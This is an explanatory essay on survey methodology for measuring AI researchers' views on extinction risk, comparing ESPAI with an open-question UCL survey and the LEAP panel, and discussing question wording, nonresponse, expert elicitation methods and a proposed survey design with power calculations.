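ESPAI's questions named human extinction, so respondents did not have to think of it themselves. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry, about 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. That figure is a share of respondents, while ESPAI's 5% median is an estimated probability, though critics of ESPAI often cite the first against the second. Both figures also depend on who agreed to take part.

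### What lists and blank boxes leave out

A closed question offers a set of answers, while an open question lets people reply in their own words. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, recommend open questions for finding out what is at the top of people's minds, because there is no list of options to draw attention to particular topics. But people mention only what occurs to them at that moment.

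Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed in 1987 how much naming possible answers in a question can change the results. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In a random group that answered in their own words, about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Another group saw those four problems on a list but could name a different one, and about 60% chose one of the four. About 1% of the first group named public schools, compared with 32% of the second.

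Inviting respondents to name something else evidently did little to offset the list's effect on their answers. In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) cite the study as evidence that people tend to choose from the listed options even when "other" is available.

Open questions can distort answers too. Schuman and Scott also asked about especially important national or world events and changes of the previous 50 years. Only about 1% of people mentioned the invention of the computer in their own words, while about 30% chose it from a list. People had probably taken the question to be about wars and politics, and the list showed them that inventions counted too, rather than persuading them that computers matter.

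Even without a list, the wording of a question directs attention. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found that about 1% of people named the environment or global warming when asked the standard question about the most important problem facing the country "today". About a quarter did when asked instead what would be the most important problem facing the world in the future if nobody did anything to stop it.

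Lists can omit answers that respondents would give on their own. *Wiki surveys*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an experiment in which Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job, using either an open question or a list of five options. Nearly 60% of the open answers matched none of the five options. ESPAI's list of eleven worrying scenarios may have had a similar problem. About 1,345 people rated the scenarios, but only 115 added one of their own.

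Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested open-ended questions experimentally and found that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns. Not mentioning an issue is weaker evidence that someone doesn't care about it, since they may care but not have thought of it, or may care slightly more about something else.

### How the UCL team arrived at 3%

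O'Donovan and colleagues started from 43,325 papers posted on a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, in four AI-related categories. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed the 4,260 who finished and clicked "yes" on the consent form. Of these, 3,718 wrote something in reply to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Probably few of those who left it blank struggled to put a worry into words. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988), Geer found that people who skipped open questions in American political surveys seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable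 to answer it.

To turn thousands of sentences into percentages, the team then sorted the answers by hand, after an experiment with topic-modeling software didn't help. One researcher grouped a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and revised to a final 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

Ananya Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in RAI UK's article that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Krosnick and Presser advise having more than one person apply such a scheme and checking that they largely agree, but O'Donovan and colleagues give no measure of agreement. This matters for the 3% because worries about advanced AI ended up in several categories:

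| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning because of automation |

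One answer in the last category predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. Someone with this worry could have given a high probability on ESPAI's extinction questions, which also cover disempowerment.

Together, these five categories cover between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. Some of these answers don't concern a catastrophe, so the share comparable to ESPAI's question is uncertain, but it is clearly a small minority.

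The percentages for all categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes. Some of the 3.4% who mentioned existential risk may therefore have also mentioned another worry, although the question asked for one thing.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and all are certain that AI will spread false information. If misinformation worries them most, 0% will name extinction when asked an open question about their greatest worry. When asked how likely extinction is, the same researchers will give a median answer of 5% without contradicting themselves.

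Comparing the UCL answers with Grace and colleagues' results for more ordinary harms shows how little a low share in the open question says about whether people are concerned:

| Worry | Share of UCL answers | ESPAI respondents who thought a similar scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 86% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | 79% |
| Malicious use (in ESPAI, dangerous groups making powerful tools) | 10.6% | 73% |
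| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |

Inequality received almost the same share of UCL answers as existential risk. Yet when the same researchers were asked about it directly, a large majority said they worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. The 3.4% figure for existential risk therefore does not show that everyone else dismisses that risk.

The percentages in the right-hand column could be too high for the opposite reason. Respondents didn't have to choose between scenarios, so they could call every one concerning, and they could rate a scenario they had never thought about.

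A skeptic can object that extinction is a special case, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which should outweigh almost any other worry. If researchers believe in such a risk, it is strange that so few mention it.

This gap exists partly because people seldom worry in proportion to expected harm. Researchers may also think the danger is decades away, or have a less lethal outcome in mind when they answer 5%. But we would also expect this gap if many researchers think about extinction only when a survey asks them about it. The UCL result is good evidence that existential risk is not prominent in most researchers' minds, but much weaker evidence of how probable they would consider it after thinking it over.

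What people mention also varies with their beliefs about future AI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities in every area) is inevitable. Even in this group, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### Objections to the premise

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined ESPAI's 2023 invitation. He told Scientific American that many of the questions take the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom, and that some ask respondents to assume HLMI will be built. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

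An answer given under that assumption is a conditional probability, so readers need to multiply it by the chance that the assumption is true:

*chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI = (chance that HLMI is ever built) × (chance of that outcome if it is built)*

A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of going extremely badly if it does, puts the overall risk at 5%. A headline that reports the 10% without its condition doubles that estimate.

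However, only ESPAI's question about long-run impact includes this assumption, and the dedicated extinction questions got similar or higher results. The assumption therefore can't explain why researchers gave substantial probabilities, although it may have put off people like Dietterich.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. A respondent who has never considered the subject therefore has little basis for an estimate. But naming a mechanism might not make the answers more cautious, because respondents gave slightly higher probabilities when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI.

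O'Donovan and colleagues reject treating AI researchers as forecasters. They argue that ESPAI treats respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little of the diversity and uncertainty among them. Karanam likewise values the UCL answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

The point about privileged knowledge is sound, particularly for questions that depend on politics and economics as much as on algorithms. The complaint about diversity is only partly right, because Grace and colleagues publish a wide spread of individual answers and emphasize how much respondents disagree. But a probability doesn't show the reason behind it, so someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears a machine with its own goals can both answer 5%.

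Grace replies to the charge that the survey dwells on extinction by pointing out that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. But the list also includes risks that are not everyday: a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing humans' role in decisions. These respondents therefore met the idea of an AI catastrophe early, though among more familiar harms.

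Since chance determined who saw the list first, comparing the two halves' later answers about extinction would show whether seeing the list affected them. A lower estimate among those who had seen it could mean that thinking about ordinary harms makes extinction seem less likely by comparison. If the estimates were the same, that would suggest the order of topics matters little.

### Who opened the surveys and who finished

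The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because the first counts everyone who started and the second only those in the final analysis. The surveys are easier to compare stage by stage:

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
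| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI did better at every stage. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because its surveyors removed non-working addresses before calculating the response rate, and the UCL team does not report doing so.

A higher response rate reduces the error from nonresponse less than one might expect. If respondents and nonrespondents differed by five percentage points in both surveys, the error would be about 4.8 points at a 4% response rate and 4.3 points at 15%. Readers cannot tell from the response rate how large that difference is.

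ESPAI's 95% completion rate leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. According to Grace, they could have seen only the first three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Many had probably left before reaching that page.

Dietterich's case shows that some people do leave because of the questions. On the impact question, 58% of 2,704 respondents (about 1,570 people) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all 492 who left would have given less than 5%, the share would fall to 49% (1,570 out of 3,196), and the median would fall just below 5%. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 32%.

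That is an extreme assumption. If half of the 492 left for unrelated reasons and would have answered like everyone else, about 54% would still give at least 5%, and the median would not move. The departures could at most have changed the headline figure slightly, but the worst-case effect is a little larger than the low dropout rate among people who had begun to answer suggests.

### What the checks on nonrespondents can detect

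About 15,200 people, or 82% of those invited, never opened ESPAI. Grace argues that most of them couldn't have decided based on their views about extinction, because the invitation did not mention risk. But it included links to previous rounds and some of the surveyors' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

In 2022 Grace also tried sending invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were 8% to 9% for every logo before further reminders. Grace describes the trial as informal, but even a careful comparison of response rates would not show whether logos affect who answers, because a logo could attract worried researchers and repel an equal number of skeptical ones.

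In 2024 the surveyors gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, out of tens of thousands of invitations. Two said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI progress. Twelve volunteers are far too few to estimate how common such objections are.

For a more systematic check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They compared gender, region, citations, the year people began their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Several groups were less likely to take part:

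- People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate.
- People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate.

The result for highly cited researchers fits a suggestion by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract junior people, who have less email to deal with.

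These imbalances matter only if the groups hold different views, and even then the effect can be small. Suppose women make up 10% of the field but 6.6% of respondents, and their average estimate of some risk is five points lower than men's. Correcting the imbalance would lower the overall average by less than 0.2 points. Different imbalances can also shift the average in opposite directions. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so having too few of them probably lowered the average. Industry researchers in the UCL survey were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They may therefore be somewhat less worried themselves, and having too few of them may have raised the average.

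This kind of check can only detect differences in information that appears on a researcher's website. Two professors with the same age, country and citation count may still have quite different opinions about AI risk. One may have followed the debate for years, while the other may find it too strange to bother with.

### Whether unfamiliar researchers stayed away

People who find the long-run future of AI an odd subject may be less inclined to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. If so, the respondents are more familiar with the questions than AI researchers in general, and the surveys understate how unfamiliar the field is with them. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their respondents were not paid, so interest probably affected who answered more than it did in ESPAI, where respondents could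 earn $50.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more readily familiar people respond. Let *s* be the share of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and suppose such people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else:

*share in the whole field = s / (s + k × (1 − s))*

In the 2023 ESPAI, about 41% of respondents said they had thought enough to have their own views. If such people were twice as likely to respond as other researchers, they make up only 26% of the field. Roughly three-quarters of AI researchers would then not say they had thought that much, compared with 59% of the sample.

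This would hardly change the estimate of risk. With the apparent swap in the published table corrected, 41% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with about 36% of the others. Weighting the first group at 26% instead of 41% lowers the overall share from 38% to 37%.

However, the calculation assumes that unfamiliar researchers who declined would have answered like unfamiliar researchers who took part. Those who took part were at least willing to consider the questions, perhaps because of the money. Some of those who declined may have been busy, but others may have thought the subject was science fiction. If many thought so, those who declined could have given much lower probabilities on average, and their job titles and citation counts would not reveal this.

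## Design choices that would make such surveys informative

The right design for a survey of AI researchers depends on what the surveyor wants to learn. To find out what researchers currently think, the surveyor should question a random sample, give them no information about the subject beforehand, and let them answer that they have no view. To find out what informed researchers would think, the surveyor has to give balanced information to a random sample rather than question researchers who chose to study the subject, because those researchers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For forecasting, a representative sample matters much less. The surveyor needs people who predict well, and has to give them time and check their predictions against events.

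ESPAI's design suits the first purpose best, although people also use its results for the other two. Most of the changes below would help it describe current opinion better, while structured elicitation and forecasting panels are mainly useful for prediction.

### Changes to an ordinary survey

| Design choice | What it fixes | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short knowledge test that includes invented terms | Shows who knows the arguments and how many people bluff | A minute or two; some people may resent a test | Strong that people over-claim, but from other subjects |
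| Asking whether respondents already had a view | Separates existing views from improvised ones | One question; people may exaggerate | Moderate |
| Item-specific scales | Removes the pull toward "agree" | Breaks comparison with older surveys | Fairly strong, with exceptions |
| Arguments from both sides | Avoids pushing people in one direction | Several minutes; changes the opinions under study | Weak for AI risk |
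| Random versions, reported separately | Shows how much the wording matters | Smaller groups; no single headline figure | Strong |
| Odds or logarithmic scales with reference events | Makes tiny probabilities easier to express | The events may themselves pull answers down | Large effect, but unclear which format is more accurate |
| Returning contradictions to the respondent | Catches misreadings | Extra time; people may patch the numbers carelessly | Thin |
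| Repeat interview | Shows whether answers are stable | A second round of invitations, and dropouts | Strong for stability, which is not the same as accuracy |

Invented terms allow a rough correction for bluffing. Suppose 21% of respondents claim to know a real concept and 6% claim to know an invented one. If people who don't know the real concept bluff at the same rate, the share who really know it is:

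*(21% − 6%) / (100% − 6%) = 16%*

The question about prior views should come before any request for a probability, since people who have just given one may not want to admit they made it up. It can also help to ask afterwards how confident they are. Kestin and Soares used a scale whose lowest answer was "Not at all confident (pure guess)", which lets people admit to guessing without refusing to answer.

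Surveyors should report the results for each version of a question separately because an average can hide a disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports on the first ESPAI round, describes the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings as logically equivalent. The surveyors found that framing affected the answers to all their prediction questions, then averaged the results from the two framings. Averaging is a reasonable compromise for someone who needs one number, but the result doesn't match either group's answers.

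Explaining percentages to respondents is easy, but the explanation has to cover the relevant range. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and that anything between 0% and 50% is "more likely not to occur". This could discourage people from writing 50% when they mean "no idea", but it doesn't help them choose between 5% and 0.5%. Reference events might help with that choice.

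The ESPAI team discarded contradictory forecasts, in which the probability fell over time. An online form could instead have shown the respondent this message: "You gave a 30% chance by 2033 and a 20% chance by 2043, but the second period includes the first. Would you like to change either answer?" Someone who had misread the format could then correct the mistake, but someone who had made up the numbers might just raise the 20% to 30%, making the answer consistent but no better considered. Surveyors should therefore keep the original answers as well as the revised ones.

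### Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions

*Structured expert elicitation* means collecting and combining expert judgments by a fixed procedure that others can check. Engineers and scientists have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The best-known version is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It works as follows:

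1. The organizers write *target questions*, whose answers nobody knows, and *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn.
2. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range. They should see a 5% chance that the truth lies below the range, a 5% chance that it lies above, and even odds that it is above or below the middle estimate.
3. The organizers give each expert an accuracy score, based on how often the truth fell in each part of the range. They also give an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
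4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may exclude experts with very low accuracy.
5. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

The accuracy score is the probability that a mismatch at least as large as the expert's would occur by chance if the expert's stated probabilities were right. An expert who answers ten calibration questions scores about 0.55 if all ten true values fall within the ranges, five on each side of the middle estimate. Another expert scores about 0.002 if six true values fall outside the ranges, three on each side, and the other four split evenly. If both gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get roughly 300 times as much weight.

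Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on this test.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy was slightly lower, but it was much more informative.

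To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, researchers randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. Experts' performance differed much more in the real panels than in the scrambled ones, so some experts were consistently better than others.

The method of averaging experts' answers matters, as one question from a study of food-borne illness shows. Organizers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. When the organizers instead averaged the experts' full probability distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, even with all experts weighted equally.

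Across all the studies, the simple average of middle estimates was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as far as the best weighted ones. Weighting reduced the error by only about another 12%, since 1.46 / 1.65 = 0.88. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly. ESPAI's surveyors already do something similar for timeline questions by averaging the curves fitted to each person's answers. Much of what the survey would gain from the classical model would therefore come from the weights, which also take the most effort. Hanea and Nane point out in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is fairly demanding to carry out.

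### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") relies on discussion instead of weights. Experts first study the question and privately give four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The organizers then show everyone the group's anonymous answers and lead a discussion of the reasons behind them. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, which the organizers average.

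According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence; participants do not have to agree. Clarifying the language would help with ESPAI's questions, since respondents could discover that they had understood "disempowerment" differently.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future measurements, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. When checked against the data, the groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' judgments, and the second round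 improved the judgments further. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* also reports accurate predictions about which scientific findings would replicate. People who helped develop the protocol produced much of this evidence, as Cooke did for the classical model, so independent tests would be valuable.

Researchers have begun using IDEA for AI risks on a small scale. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI on cybercrime. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. Each of these 50 estimates needed a range and a written reason, and few of ESPAI's respondents would do that much work for $50.

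Surveys with several rounds can keep most of their participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a three-round study of 272 experts, 79% of whom completed every round. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lost 51% of its experts and 19% of its superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. Tournament participants who joined the discussion complained about slow replies in long comment threads, and one had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Several would have preferred live calls or smaller teams.

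Discussion can clear up misunderstandings without settling substantive disagreements. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's four months of debate did not materially change either side's views.

### No calibration question resembles extinction

The main objection to using these methods to estimate extinction risk is that nobody can check the answers. Cooke's calibration questions have to come from the experts' own field, and human extinction has no past cases. Sarma and colleagues note that even for more ordinary predictions about advanced AI, the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate experts against.

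Rare events of other kinds are a poor substitute. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. There is a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen, but that chance would still be 26% if the forecaster were right. So 300 questions are barely enough to reveal a tenfold error, and a typical elicitation has 10 to 20.

Defenders can reply that calibration questions measure a general skill. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that people with a record of accurate forecasts tend to continue forecasting accurately. Someone who is regularly overconfident about next year's AI benchmarks is probably overconfident about the next century too. When there is no time to build a record, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest using other signs of skill, such as how people go about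 forecasting or how well they predict other forecasters' answers.

This reply supports giving less weight to people who are clearly bad at estimating uncertainty, but it doesn't help much in choosing between skilled people who disagree about extinction. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups make the same predictions for 2030, the results can't show which group is right about 2100.

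### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run an alternative to ESPAI since June 2025. It surveys the same people every month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) lists 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

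LEAP's organizers look for prominent people whom policymakers might consult, so its panel does not represent people who publish machine learning papers. Only about 7% of the people on the institute's full lists for the four groups had completed a survey by November 2025, compared with ESPAI's 15% response rate. The organizers weight the answers to match the people they set out to recruit and report that this doesn't change their main conclusions, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences in opinion.

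Those who take part work harder than ESPAI's respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, with background data for each question, and many wrote out their reasons. Most questions also have detailed rules for deciding the right answer, so the institute can score forecasts and pay more for accurate ones. One common scoring rule penalizes the squared error:

*penalty = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't*

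Under this rule, respondents minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.33 for answering 90%.

LEAP asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, and a quarter gave it less than 30%. The median forecast's squared-error penalty will be 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. For the most skeptical quarter, the penalty will be more than 0.49 if the answer is yes and less than 0.09 if it is no. ESPAI's extinction questions can never produce this kind of feedback.

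Because the panel is permanent, the institute can also ask the same people a question again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repetition. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Nine months later, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times gave a forecast within one level of their first.

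That is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most forecasts were close together to begin with. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of one level, for instance, about 52% of randomly paired respondents would also be within a level of each other. The average expert forecast rose by 0.2 levels, which may reflect real progress in AI. To separate learning from instability, surveyors would have to ask some people again after only a few weeks, when little has happened to change their minds.

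LEAP has since asked about catastrophes too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for a future in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and for one in which it progresses rapidly:

| Catastrophe by | Median expert if progress is slow | Median expert if progress is rapid |
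|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These questions are clearer than ESPAI's because they specify a deadline, a death toll and an assumption about progress. The same people also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, so analysts can check whether each person's two answers are consistent. Assuming rapid progress, their median for 2100 was 15%, which is higher than the 10% for AI alone, as it should be.

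The results are not directly comparable with ESPAI's, because killing a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction. Several of the medians are also round numbers, so experts are still tempted to answer 5% or 10% even when the questions are careful. But the 0.08% shows that experts will give much smaller numbers when they think an event is that unlikely.

### The dispute over the three scenarios

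LEAP's first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Its report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, November 2025) quotes the question that panelists received. For each scenario, they predicted what percentage of the panel would pick it at the end of 2030 as the closest match to AI's progress. Their answers are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. Similarly, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

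The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the survey's report mixed up three questions. Panelists predicted how the panel's vote would divide among the scenarios, but a footnote described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose each scenario, and the main text presented them as the probability that each scenario would happen.

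These can have quite different answers. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens but 20% to report it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is:

*0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%*

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. It is 36% if the penalty is the squared error, but 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes, if the penalty is the absolute error. Few panelists would have worked this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted answering a different question from the one on the form.

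The institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that the institute can count votes, whereas a direct question would be hard to score because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal accepts this point.

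Bouchard raised another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. Because this was the lowest option, panelists may have treated considerable progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Only randomly assigning panelists to different sets of scenarios could show how much the choice of scenarios affected their answers.

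The dispute shows the risk of making a question less direct so that it can be scored. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence avoids part of the problem by asking for the *probability* that most panelists will agree it exists, but the answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. titotal proposes asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is, and adding separate questions that the institute can score.

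### A design for one extinction question

Suppose a surveyor wants to know what probability machine learning researchers assign to human extinction from AI, and how much their answers depend on the format. The surveyor could recruit from the same six publication venues as ESPAI, offer the same $50 payment, and send an invitation that doesn't mention risk.

Before the main question, respondents rate how well they know six real concepts from AI safety and two invented ones, such as "Verhoeven containment". They then answer the question "Before today, had you formed a view on how likely AI is to cause human extinction?" The choices are "yes, with a rough number in mind", "yes, but without a number" and "no". The survey records their answer, and everyone continues to the main question.

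**The question.** The wording is the same for everyone:

*Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. AI causes extinction if it would not have happened without AI systems or people's use of them. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before the end of 2100?*

Respondents can choose "I can't give an estimate". The surveyor then asks those who do for their best guess and records it separately. A later question covers permanent disempowerment without extinction, so respondents don't have to combine the two outcomes in one estimate.

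Half of the respondents give probabilities as percentages, with decimals allowed, and half as "1 in X". Within each group, a random half first see four reference events in the format they will use: a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a die landing on five (1 in 6), dying in a car accident over a lifetime (about 1 in 100) and dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000). Unlike the experiment with college graduates, this design separates the effect of the format from that of the examples and includes common events as well as rare ones.

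As a check, respondents next estimate the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. If this estimate is lower than their answer for AI, the form points out the contradiction and lets them change either number. Those who used odds also see their answer as a percentage, in case they entered a larger X to express a larger risk. The main analysis uses the original answers, because the check could affect the versions differently.

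Three weeks after the first survey, the surveyor asks everyone the same questions again in the same format. A randomly chosen half first read two short essays of equal length, in random order, one by a researcher who takes the risk seriously and one by a researcher who doesn't. The other half read nothing, so changes in their answers show how stable opinions are. The difference between the halves shows the effect of the arguments. If 60% of 2,140 respondents return, the surveyor could reliably detect an effect of about eight percentage points. People who return may be more interested than those who don't, so the report should compare the original answers of returning and non-returning respondents.

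The surveyor publishes the analysis plan before collecting the main data:

1. Use a pilot of 200 people to choose a threshold near the median, perhaps 1%. The main result is the share of respondents who answer at or above it.
2. Compare that share between percentages and odds, and between people who saw the reference events and people who didn't.
3. Publish the full distribution of answers for each of the four versions, without combining them into one headline figure.
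4. Report people with and without a prior view separately, and show how the result changes if those who couldn't give an estimate are left out.
5. Measure familiarity as the average rating for the real concepts minus the average for the invented ones, and test whether the effect of format is smaller among more familiar people.

It helps to decide in advance how to interpret the results. If percentages and odds produce similar answers, critics can no longer attribute the result to the percentage format. If the answers differ only among respondents without a prior view, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If they differ just as much among respondents with a prior view, even researchers who have thought about extinction don't have a stable number to report.

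### How many respondents the design needs

ESPAI offers a realistic example of a modest wording effect. On its extinction questions, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance when there was no deadline, and 41% did so with a limit of 100 years. Surveyors usually want at least 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each version is:

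*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.47 × 0.53 + 0.41 × 0.59] / (0.47 − 0.41)² ≈ 1,070*

The full design needs about 2,140 people, or 535 for each of the four versions. That is enough to test both the format and the reference events, because each respondent counts in both comparisons. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, the surveyor would have to invite about 14,300 researchers, fewer than ESPAI invited in 2023. First-round payments would total $107,000.

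Testing whether familiarity changes the effect takes far more people, since the surveyor has to measure the gap twice, in half the sample each time, and then compare two uncertain results. The table assumes an average gap of six points and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar respondents:

| Gap among unfamiliar people | Gap among familiar people | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0 points | 1,070 |
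| 9 points | 3 points | 4,280 |
| 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 17,100 |

The middle row requires 8,560 respondents in total and about 57,000 invitations, three times as many as ESPAI sent. A single survey of these venues could therefore show that familiarity removes a six-point gap entirely, but not that it reduces the gap by two-thirds.

Comparing percentages with odds is more promising because the gap may be much larger. If asking for odds lowered the share above the threshold from 50% to 30%, about 90 people per version would be enough to detect it. If the gap were 30 points among unfamiliar researchers and 10 among familiar ones, about 360 people per version could reveal that difference, and the design already has 1,070 per version.
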